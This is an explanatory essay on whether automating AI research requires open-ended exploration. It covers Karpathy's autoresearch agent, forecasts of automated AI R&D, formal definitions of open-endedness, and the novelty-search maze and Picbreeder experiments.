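# Open-endedness and novelty as requirements for automating AI research

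## What is open-ended research, and why might automating research need it?

In open-ended research, people follow up whatever looks promising instead of working towards a goal set in advance, and they often finish with a different question from the one they began with. The term comes from computer science, where an open-ended system is one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The standard example is biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years without aiming at any of them. Some researchers think that science, including AI research, works in much the same way. If they are right, AI systems that only get better at the tasks people give them will not be enough to automate research.

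In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) gave an AI agent the program that trains a small language model and left it to run overnight. The agent edits the program, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and judges the result only by the model's error on text held back from training. It keeps the edit if the error fell, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred a night. The agent may change almost anything in the training program, including the model's architecture, but not the file that holds the test.

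The other case comes from Thomas Sheppard's undergraduate internship at a company that made industrial diamonds, used machine learning to tune its recipes, and threw out batches that looked poor. Sheppard kept analysing one poor batch because it was odd, and its samples turned out to be the ones the company needed. Further advances followed from them. Sheppard tells the story in *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Lila Sciences' profile of its own team, which Sheppard later joined. It is an anecdote from someone already persuaded of the value of open-endedness, and nobody has counted how often interns studied odd batches and found nothing useful. It still shows the behaviour at issue, which is changing what you work on in response to a result that scored badly.

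Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, define an agent as a language-model system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing something (a file, the output of a program) and acting until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers a prompt once is not an agent. The scaffold, which they also call the harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent, such as its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. Karpathy's scaffold is thin, consisting mainly of a page of instructions that a human edits. An objective is a goal that someone sets in advance, with a score that measures how close a candidate is to it. Hill climbing, or greedy search, means keeping a change only if it raises the score (or, for an error, lowers it).

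Hill climbing has a well-known weakness: it discards every change that makes results worse now, including those that would have led to an improvement two changes later. For example, a new training method may do badly until someone retunes the settings around it, and a strict hill climber discards it before then. Karpathy's agent is less prone to this problem because a language model can predict it and make both changes in one edit. Advocates of open-ended search think combining changes in this way doesn't fully solve the problem, since the intermediate results that make a discovery possible (its stepping stones) often look nothing like the discovery.

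### What hangs on the answer

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress rest on AI taking over AI research. The best-developed is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which AI first automates coding and then "research taste", which covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. AI systems then improve themselves without human researchers, with outcomes ranging from a takeoff within months to a process that fizzles out. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues from the same group wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their forecasts shifted most in response to an estimate by METR, an organisation that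 measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) dates from February, before METR's newer estimate, and gives a later date. It also does not distinguish research taste from software engineering.

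The AI Futures Project tracks two skills, coding and taste, so it must count the ability to find a question nobody has posed as part of taste. In November, one of the group's methods extended recent gains in taste in a straight line, which reaches the top human level by the end of 2027. If finding such questions takes the same sort of skill as picking the better of two experiments, only more of it, the line is a fair guide. If it takes a different skill, AI could reach the top human level on measures of taste and still be unable to find new questions.

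Whether automating AI research requires open-endedness also affects whether it would happen before AI is generally capable. If optimizing measurable goals is enough, a system that is mediocre at most human work could still automate AI research, and the acceleration would start before AI was generally capable. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, consider open-ended creativity a core part of what people mean by general intelligence. If they are right and research needs this creativity, a system that could automate research would already be most of the way to general intelligence, so automated research would arrive with general intelligence or not long before it.

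### Two claims that are easy to run together

The necessity claim is that automating AI research requires open-ended exploration. The capability claim is that current agents lack it.

According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), Ed Hughes of Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 talk that an AI that does science has to innovate, and that to automate innovation "you need open-endedness". The startup Recursive makes a weaker claim. Its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, says that self-improving AI with open-ended algorithms is the fastest path to superintelligence, which could be true even if a slower path without open-endedness also led there.

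In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give the most direct reply to the objection that choosing which problems to work on matters most, and that humans still do it. They argue that ideas on the scale of the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are already good at that. So they expect progress to accelerate even if AI never acquires good research taste, with humans spending their time on the small fraction of the work that involves setting direction.

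They also cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits the possible speed-up. If a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes instantaneous, the whole speeds up by a factor of at most 1/*s*. If humans keep 5% of the work, the limit is a factor of twenty, which would be an enormous acceleration even if machines did no open-ended exploration. But this assumes that the research directions are good. Running twenty times as many experiments on a question that leads nowhere adds almost nothing. The claim that automating research needs open-endedness is therefore much stronger for full automation than for a large speed-up, and it gets stronger the sooner existing ideas run out.

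The evidence for the capability claim comes from testing agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a small sample, and an agent can fail to answer an open question for reasons other than a failure to explore, such as giving up early or misreading its own results.

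The claim that research needs open-ended exploration and the claim that agents can't do it are independent, and they give a reason to expect automation later than forecast only if both are true. If research needs exploration but agents can already do it, or could with a better scaffold, the need would not delay automation. If agents explore badly but optimizing a score is enough to make progress, automation would still be close. The two claims also need separate evidence. Agents failing a test doesn't show that research needs the ability it measures, and the history of accidental discoveries doesn't show what current agents can do. The claim about agents has to be retested with each new generation of models.

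### New to whom?

Both claims depend on the word "new", which people use in at least three senses. An idea can be new to the system that produces it. If Karpathy's agent tries a training schedule that has been in textbooks for years, the schedule is new only relative to that night's log. Search algorithms mostly measure this kind of novelty, because they can compare a candidate only with their own archive of earlier ones. An idea can also be new to a field, which can be a real contribution, as when researchers who train language models pick up a technique that statisticians have used for decades. Finally, an idea can be new to history, meaning that nobody has had it before. Hughes's example of machine innovation comes close to that. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, found a way to multiply matrices of one small size that beat a record from 1969.

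Research has to produce ideas that are new to the field, because rediscovering what is already known does not advance it. Novelty to the system also matters because it keeps a search from repeating itself. Language models make these two kinds of novelty harder to tell apart. A model is trained on much of what the field has published, so an idea can be new to the run and absent from everything the agent looked up, yet still appear in the model's training text.

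Novelty alone is also easy to produce. Hughes gives the example of static on a television screen, which is always new but never useful. By contrast, Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, was new and changed how people understand the game. Stanley and his co-authors add that an invention's value depends on the observer's situation. For example, gears on a bicycle are an innovation only where there are hills and someone who wants to climb them.

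### New means and new ends

Move 37 and AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm were new ways to reach existing goals. The goal of Move 37 was to win at Go, and people already wanted matrix algorithms with fewer multiplications and could count them. A result can therefore be new to history without the system choosing what to look for. Conversely, an agent that stops trying to lower the error and investigates why one experiment behaved strangely has chosen a new goal for itself, even if many people have asked the same question before.

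Current agents are far better at working out how to reach a goal than at choosing one. Anthropic says that in its own engineering, humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude's judgment about which goals to choose still has large gaps. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting program has, so comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative than the figure of 52.

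Stanley, Lehman and Soros described the same divide in evolutionary algorithms in 2017. Novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, finds many ways for a simulated robot to walk but eventually runs out of sensible new ones. Natural evolution avoids this by creating new problems along with its solutions. Trees, for example, were a solution to the problem of survival, and once they existed, giraffes could evolve to feed on them.

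Most work on self-improving AI studies how to meet a given objective, not how to choose one. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and who checks the improvement, and they point out that both scales take the objective as given. Nearly all of the papers study improvement against a fixed outside test. Better tests would help such systems, but Chen and colleagues think that choosing what is worth testing comes first and that better tests do not settle that choice.

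The boundary is not always sharp, because one goal can serve another. "Find out why this run failed" is the goal for an afternoon and also a means to a better model. Sheppard's diamonds are also ambiguous. By Sheppard's account, they were what the company had needed all along, which suggests that the goal never changed and the quality score measured it poorly. A better score might have identified them. The claim that automating research needs open-endedness is strongest when nobody could have written a score beforehand that would have identified the discovery.

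### From artificial life to company laboratories

Open-endedness began as a puzzle about evolution. In 1969 the biologist Conrad Waddington speculated about the conditions that let evolution keep producing diversity. Artificial life researchers then tried to reproduce this in software. Thomas Ray's Tierra and the later Avida were worlds of evolving computer code, while other worlds contained simulated creatures that chased and ate one another. The researchers hoped for an explosion of complexity that nobody had programmed. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of measurements, called activity statistics, to tell how open-ended such a world was, and Alastair Channon's world Geb eventually passed the hardest test based on them. Few people were satisfied with this result. Stanley and colleagues recall that anyone watching these worlds could see creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster,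 but not much else.

Picbreeder, a website built in 2007 by Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, and his students, changed the direction of open-endedness research. Visitors breed images by picking the ones they like. Stanley picked one that looked like an alien's face, and some generations later its descendants looked like a racing car. He and his student Joel Lehman went on to develop novelty search, which let researchers pursue open-endedness without first building a whole world. Quality-diversity methods followed, which look for many different solutions, each good of its kind. One team used them to give a robot a set of gaits to fall back on if damaged, and the work made the cover of *Nature*.

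The field was still tiny in 2017, when Stanley, Lehman and Soros called it a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of. Companies then took it up. Stanley worked at Uber's AI laboratory and led an open-endedness team at OpenAI, where he, Lehman and colleagues had language models suggest changes to programs. Tim Rocktäschel led a team working on open-endedness and self-improvement at Google DeepMind. Researchers there trained an agent in a simulated world with about 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, so it had to work out each task's rules by experiment.

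With language models, work on open-endedness extended to AI research itself. The Tokyo company Sakana AI lists its steps in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 it had language models invent training methods for language models, and it began The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea through experiments to a finished paper. The Darwin Gödel Machine followed in 2025. It keeps a growing family of agents that rewrite their own code, and it more than doubled its starting score on a standard test of software repair. The company has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In 2025 Stanley started a team at Lila Sciences, which runs automated laboratories for chemistry, materials and medicine. The team now has nine members, including Lehman and Sheppard.

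Rocktäschel left to co-found Recursive, whose other founders include Jeff Clune, a long-time open-endedness researcher. In *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, a May 2026 interview, the company's Richard Socher distinguishes its aim from the ordinary use of AI to make something better, which Socher calls "just improvement". Recursive wants to automate the whole process, including coming up with ideas. Its first published results, in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, came from a system that borrows principles from open-ended algorithms. The company tested the system on tasks with clear metrics and quick feedback, including training a small language model on the NanoChat Autoresearch benchmark.

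## When does a system count as open-ended?

Recursive's system worked towards a fixed score in its first tests, and whether such a system can be open-ended depends on the definition. Several later papers use the definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024).

### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be images, game-playing policies or research papers. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer has a statistical model that predicts any later one. A loss function measures how badly the model predicted the actual artifact. Hughes and colleagues write ℓ(t, T) for the loss on artifact T when the observer has seen only the first t. A high loss means that the artifact surprised the observer. E is the average over whatever is random in the system.

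The system shows novelty if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

No matter at what time t the observer stops learning, every later artifact T is eventually followed by one that the observer would predict even worse.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that an observer who has seen more of the sequence will predict any given future artifact better than one who has seen less. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if both conditions hold.

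The simplest loss that satisfies both is ℓ(t, T) = T − t, which is how far ahead the observer has to predict.

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |

The loss increases along each row (novelty) and decreases down each column (learnability). The same holds for any other numbers, since looking one artifact further ahead always adds 1 to the loss and having seen one more always subtracts 1.

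Novelty is a loose condition because it requires the prediction loss to grow, but not by any minimum amount. A loss of 1 − 1/(T − t + 1) passes, even though it rises through 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75 and always stays below 1. Learnability is stricter because it requires every artifact to make every later one easier to predict, so a real laboratory that published one paper on an unrelated side topic would fail. Hughes and colleagues suggest a more practical version, in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make the prediction worse.

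### Noisy televisions

Each condition excludes a different kind of randomness. A television that shows only static behaves like a die rolled forever. An observer soon learns that each face comes up one time in six, and from then on the loss is about 2.6 bits on every roll. No later artifact is harder to predict than the ones before it, so the television fails the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues say the television stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution. Read strictly, their formula excludes it from the first frame, because an observer who stops learning at any moment predicts all later frames equally badly.

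Suppose someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each with its own pattern of noise. Every switch can surprise the observer, but an observer who has watched a hundred channels predicts the next no better than one who has watched three, so the system is not learnable.

Hughes and colleagues give a research laboratory as an example of an open-ended system. The artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student at another laboratory. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict.

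### Who is watching, and for how long

The definition has no separate term for whether an artifact is interesting. Instead, the loss function accounts for this by selecting the features the observer cares to predict. The student, for example, ignores a paper's font and pays attention to its method. The observer has to choose the loss function without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the real artifacts, invent an open-ended sequence and call the system open-ended.

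The same system can therefore count as open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn from them, an alien that knew all of aerospace engineering would understand them without being surprised, and only a human student would find them both novel and learnable. Memory matters too. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will find the sequence open-ended until they start forgetting the early ones, because someone who has forgotten the definition of a derivative can't follow an article on the chain rule.

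A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them over any horizon. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated world of changing tasks, is finitely open-ended. An observer trying to predict its abilities keeps seeing new ones, and they arrive in an order that makes sense because the training favours tasks at the edge of what the agent can learn. After about a month of training, the novelty levels off. A bigger network and more tasks both raise this limit, so it depends partly on the agent and partly on its world.

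AlphaGo is the other main example. Its artifacts are the successive policies it produced while training against itself. Expert players found its moves improbable, then improved by studying them, and still lost to later versions. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow, because self-play within one game can't combine insights from different fields.

AlphaGo's only objective was to win, so the definition does not require a system to choose its own goals or do without a score. A system that only optimizes can be open-ended in this sense, as long as observers keep being surprised by its new solutions and learning from them. Other researchers use the word in a stronger sense. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents living in a simulated world, reserves it for processes with no predefined final objective. Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, came closer to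 that usage in the abstract of his 2025 ICLR keynote, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, which contrasts open-endedness with "narrow objective optimization". People arguing about whether AI research needs open-endedness often switch between the two senses.

### Rival definitions

Earlier accounts of open-endedness came mostly from people who simulate evolution, and these accounts describe what a world must contain. In 2014 Soros and Stanley gave four necessary conditions. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting it, as trees did by giving giraffes leaves to eat. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world. The way the system encodes individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

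Hughes and colleagues map these four conditions onto their own, with novelty covering the second and fourth and learnability generalising the first. The match between learnability and the first condition is weak, because a minimal criterion determines which individuals survive, whereas learnability concerns what an observer can predict. A builder can use the four conditions to design a system, but the inequalities for novelty and learnability only help to judge what the system produces. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) collects several more lists of requirements from the evolutionary literature, including unbounded diversity and continuing adaptation, and notes that researchers have had to refine each of them in light of later evidence.

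Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, also define open-endedness relative to an observer. They call a process open-ended if, no matter how long it has run, it will later produce something the observer considers new. This definition is simpler than Hughes's and admits more systems. For example, a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever meets it for any observer who counts each number as new, but fails Hughes's test as soon as the observer works out the rule, because the loss is zero from then on.

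Zhu and Van Roy (2026) of Stanford make the most direct challenge in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. An agent might try an endless series of strategies, each surprising and each helpful in predicting the next, and never learn anything that improves its performance.

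Their alternative measures useful information. They work with bandits, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward that depends on some unknown fact θ about the environment. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action A worth at least ρ:

B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with expected reward ≥ ρ

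An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. An environment with eight slot machines isn't open-ended, because naming the best machine takes at most three bits, so there is soon nothing useful left to learn, however large the payouts. An environment with infinitely many unrelated machines isn't open-ended either, because the average bit-equivalent grows at most logarithmically.

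Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, adds a fixed, unknown amount to the reward. The amounts average −1, and only about one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent that considers only the first hundred switches can never use more than a hundred bits of information. An agent that applies a standard algorithm to the whole row at once turns on so many bad switches that its expected reward falls without limit. A third agent succeeds by starting with a few switches and considering more as it learns.

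This definition captures something that Hughes's leaves out, but it needs a reward, and in the hard cases in research, nobody has a score yet. Zhu and Van Roy also point out that it covers only bandits, where an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. In research, actions often do change the situation, because building one tool makes other experiments possible.

### Attempts to measure it

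The definition makes a testable claim once the observer is specified. Hughes and colleagues propose using humans, language models (as in OMNI, which relies on a model to judge what people find interesting), or a predictor trained on the artifacts as they arrive as the observer.

*ROTATE* (2025) applies the definition to a working system, which trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in games such as Overcooked, where players run a kitchen together. The observer is the agent in training, and the artifacts are the teammates that the system generates for it. The loss is regret, which is how much worse a teammate does with this agent than with its ideal partner. The argument for novelty is that the system builds each new teammate to maximize the agent's regret. But novelty does not automatically follow, because the system builds each teammate against the latest version of the agent,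 while the condition compares how well one frozen earlier version would do with successive teammates. The evidence for learnability is that the agent's results with a separate test set of unseen teammates improve over training. This is a fair sign of learning, though the condition concerns the system's own future artifacts.

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a vision-language model in place of a human observer. A search program tries many simulated worlds and keeps those whose images, as the model represents them, differ most from the nearest earlier image in the same run. This "open-endedness" score measures only novelty, not learnability. The choice of model probably still helps to exclude unlearnable novelty, since a model trained on meaningful pictures is likely to represent most frames of static similarly, which would give them a low score.

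Neither attempt involves research. A research version could compare how well language models with different training cutoffs predict the findings of later papers.

### Why superhuman AI might need it

Hughes and colleagues define superhuman intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Humans, individually and as societies, accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention. An AI that couldn't do this would fall short of humans at something important, so they conclude that superhuman AI must be open-ended.

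This argument is persuasive if endless invention counts as one of the tasks, but that is most of what it sets out to show. Another problem is that open-endedness depends on the observer. An average Go player eventually stops learning from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, because its play becomes too strange to imitate. Similarly, an AI whose discoveries no human could follow would stop being open-ended for humans without becoming any less intelligent. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system would no longer count as open-ended, and they think humans must be able to follow a system's discoveries for it to be safe and useful. That is a good reason to want superhuman AI to be open-ended for us, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI has to be.

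Hughes and colleagues then argue that foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie today's chatbots, are not open-ended. A model trained on a fixed dataset has learned that dataset's distribution, so the distribution must be learnable. An observer who can also learn it will eventually be surprised only by chance, as with the static. A larger dataset would not solve this, because people seldom record how ideas develop, including what they tried and why they changed course. Hughes and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect the right dataset in advance, though they don't rule out that it could be assembled. They expect the fastest route to be a model that gathers its own data by proposing hypotheses and testing them.

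This argument requires an observer who can model the whole training set, which no human can do. Hughes and colleagues grant that foundation models may therefore look open-ended to people, but argue that the models' limits show up on narrower tasks such as planning. Their evidence for this is from 2023 and 2024 and concerns much weaker models than today's.

### Agents that experiment and remember

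Hughes and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the fixed-data argument. A model's output depends on its context, the text it takes as input, and the context can change even when the model doesn't. They say a model could in principle recombine ideas in an open-ended way if something outside it checked which combinations were valid.

An agent that runs experiments has such a check. Each time Karpathy's agent tests an edit, it gets a number that was in no dataset. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why this matters with the data-processing inequality from information theory. By this theorem, processing data can't create information about the outside world that the data didn't contain. A model that trains on its own output and grades itself is therefore closed, however much text it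 produces. A system that runs experiments, reads instruments or submits proofs to a checker can find out that it was wrong, even with no human involved.

A system can also produce novelty without new information. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaGo surprised people because nobody had the computing power to work those moves out. Zenil and colleagues point out more generally that different search procedures can reveal different parts of the same information. For an observer with limited time, a search through what the data already imply can keep producing novel results for a long while.

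Memory matters because discoveries have to build on each other. Without it, each session starts from the same model and tends to find the same things. In *TerraLingua* the agents' weights never change, so any lasting growth has to come from their surroundings, which include texts that later generations can read and modify. These texts branched into families that built on earlier ones, and the agents also made attempts at government. This shows that frozen models can accumulate a culture, but not that the culture would keep producing anything new. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts Hughes's definition and places models with memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents, which seems right. Experiments and memory remove the reason for ruling out agents with frozen weights, but whether a given agent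 keeps producing surprising results has to be measured.

### Does the argument reach AI research?

The argument about superhuman intelligence doesn't carry over directly, because automating AI research takes far less than beating humans at nearly everything. Hughes explicitly connected the argument to AI research in the 2025 talk that Air Street Press reported, proposing "AI²", AI that does AI research. It would use language models to suggest theories that an experiment could refute, write the experiments, and improve itself with the results.

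The laboratory example gives a better argument for the necessity claim. If the output of AI research is novel and learnable to people in the field, then a system that fully replaces the researchers has to produce output of that kind. This makes the claim close to true by definition, but it also means the claim requires little of the system. It restricts the output and leaves the method open, so a system that did nothing but raise a score could satisfy it, as AlphaGo did. It also requires only finite open-endedness. AdA's novelty lasted about a month, and an automated laboratory that kept going for a few years before levelling off would be enough for most of the acceleration that forecasters worry about.

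## Why might a search for novelty find what a search for the goal misses?

Lehman and Stanley (2008) argued in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* that following a score can lead a search away from an ambitious goal. This is the best-known reason to expect that raising a score often won't be enough, although it was for AlphaGo.

### Deception and stepping stones

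A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull. If you measure progress by how close your fingers are to being out, you will keep pulling. To get free, you first have to push them further in, which counts as moving backward by that measure. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the trap to illustrate deception, where improving the score for an objective leads away from reaching it. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't solve it in a reasonable time. By this definition, people usually find out that a problem is deceptive when such an algorithm fails to solve it.

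The finger trap needs only one step in the wrong direction, but a harder problem may need many. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is as a guide. Karpathy's agent could run into the same trouble, because its five-minute test would reject a model design that learns slowly at first but overtakes the others after a week.

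Stanley and Lehman extended the argument beyond computing in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Their main historical example is the vacuum tube, which channels electric current through a vacuum. Early electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't thinking about computers, and someone thinking only about computation would have had no reason to invent one. Similarly, microwave ovens came from the magnetron tubes that powered radar, after Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Stanley and Lehman propose that, as a general rule, people almost never invented the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind.

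If the stepping stones to a distant goal don't resemble it, nobody can identify them by how close they look to the goal. Stanley and Lehman advise collecting whatever is new, since anything new might lead to something else. Novelty search implements this advice as an algorithm.

### How novelty search works

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, makes slightly altered copies of the best ones, and repeats. Novelty search changes only the scoring, giving high scores to candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they are closer to the goal.

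The experimenter first chooses how to describe a candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates where a robot in a maze ends up. All the ways of steering that finish in the same spot then count as one behaviour. Novelty search therefore differs from trying every possibility, because the endless ways to steer the robot lead to a limited number of end points.

The algorithm then calculates each candidate's sparseness, which is the mean distance between its behaviour and the k most similar behaviours so far:

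ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest behaviour to x, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The algorithm looks for these neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates whose sparseness exceeded a threshold when they appeared. The candidates with the highest sparseness become the parents of the next generation. The algorithm uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

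Suppose the archive holds robots that ended at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the goal lies at (1, 3) behind a wall. Two new robots, A and B, are altered copies of the one that ended at (1, 0), 3 units from the goal. With k = 2 and no other robots to compare them with, they score as follows.

| Robot | Ends at | Distance to goal | Distances to two nearest behaviours | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
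| A | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (4, 0) | 4.24 | 3 and 3.16 | 3.08 |

Hill climbing from (1, 0) keeps A, which is half a unit closer to the goal, and rejects B, which novelty search keeps. If the way around the wall starts on the right, B can lead around it, while A's descendants will get stuck at the wall.

The calculation doesn't favour B for that reason. A robot that ended at (1, −3), directly away from the goal, would have the same sparseness of 3.08. But once B is in the archive, a robot that ends at (4, 0.5) scores only 1.77, so the search moves on to places that no robot has reached. In an enclosed maze, the places beyond the wall eventually become some of the few that are still new.

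Lehman and Stanley also expect novelty search to move roughly from simple behaviours to complex ones. They combine it with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks, starting with very small ones and gradually adding connections. In the task of making a two-legged robot walk, the first networks make the robot fall over, and novelty search rewards falling over in different ways. Once it has used these up, the robot can do something new only by staying upright for a while.

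*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux and Laflaquière, 2020) gives another reason why novelty search beats random change. Novelty search favours candidates that are "very mobile" in the space of behaviours, and so promotes evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to keep producing useful variation. The paper found this even when the space of behaviours had limits.

### The maze experiments

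In their 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot with six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. NEAT evolved the network that steered the robot. They ran NEAT three ways with the same settings, selecting robots by how close to the goal they finished, by how sparse the area around their final position was, or at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

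Both mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. In the hard maze, a search had to produce robots that finished much farther from the goal before it could find one that reached it. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty search | Objective search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tested |

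In the medium maze, closeness to the goal was a useful guide, though novelty search needed only a third as many evaluations. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. The difference was less dramatic for the walking robot. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, and the best walked 13.7 metres. Robots from objective search averaged 2.9 metres, and the best walked 6.8 metres.

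Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it proves that deception can make a search guided by a sensible score fail, but it doesn't show how common such problems are. In the book's broader test on hundreds of randomly generated mazes, novelty search and objective search both failed more often as the mazes became more complicated, but objective search got worse much faster. Stanley and Lehman conclude that no method, including novelty search, can reliably reach a particular ambitious target.

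Novelty search also needs many trials. Its successful runs in the hard maze tested about 35,000 robots on average, which takes little compute in a simple simulation. At a hundred experiments a night, Karpathy's agent would need almost a year to run that many.

### Breeding pictures

On Picbreeder, people took the place of the novelty score. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a site where a small network drew each image by calculating every pixel's brightness and colour from its position. Visitors saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked, and got 15 altered offspring. They could repeat this as often as they wanted. Here too NEAT changed the networks and let them grow, so the images could become more complex. When visitors were satisfied, they published an image, and anyone else could continue from it, which the paper calls branching.

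People tire after 10 or 20 generations, which had limited earlier programs of this kind, and branching helped with this problem. The average published image had about 151 generations behind it, spread over roughly ten earlier published images. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 images, 88% of which had started as a branch of another. The images included faces, animals, landscapes and planets, whereas networks the researchers evolved by random selection drew structured patterns that didn't look like anything in particular.

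The site's records allow a rough test of the idea that good results come from unpromising ancestors. Visitors could rate images, and most of the 763 that made the top-rated list did not have a top-rated parent, which supports the idea. Top-rated images had more top-rated children than images in general (0.37 on average, against 0.09), but four times as many users branched from them (1.09 on average, against 0.27). The extra branching could explain the whole difference, so the difference is not clear evidence that ratings are a useful guide.

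Secretan and colleagues report weaknesses in Picbreeder. Most visitors never evolved anything, and the ten most prolific users, about 2% of those registered, made over half of the top-rated images. The number of generations behind an image also had almost no correlation with its rating.

### Trying to breed the skull on purpose

One of the best-known Picbreeder images looks like a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve it and five other published images again, this time as targets. They used Picbreeder's networks and evolutionary algorithm but replaced the human with a score for how closely each candidate resembled the target, based on the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring ones. They also made the population ten times larger and let each run last up to 30,000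 generations.

| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The original skull evolved over 74 generations of 15 images, about 1,100 images in all. Each failed run went through about 4.5 million images.

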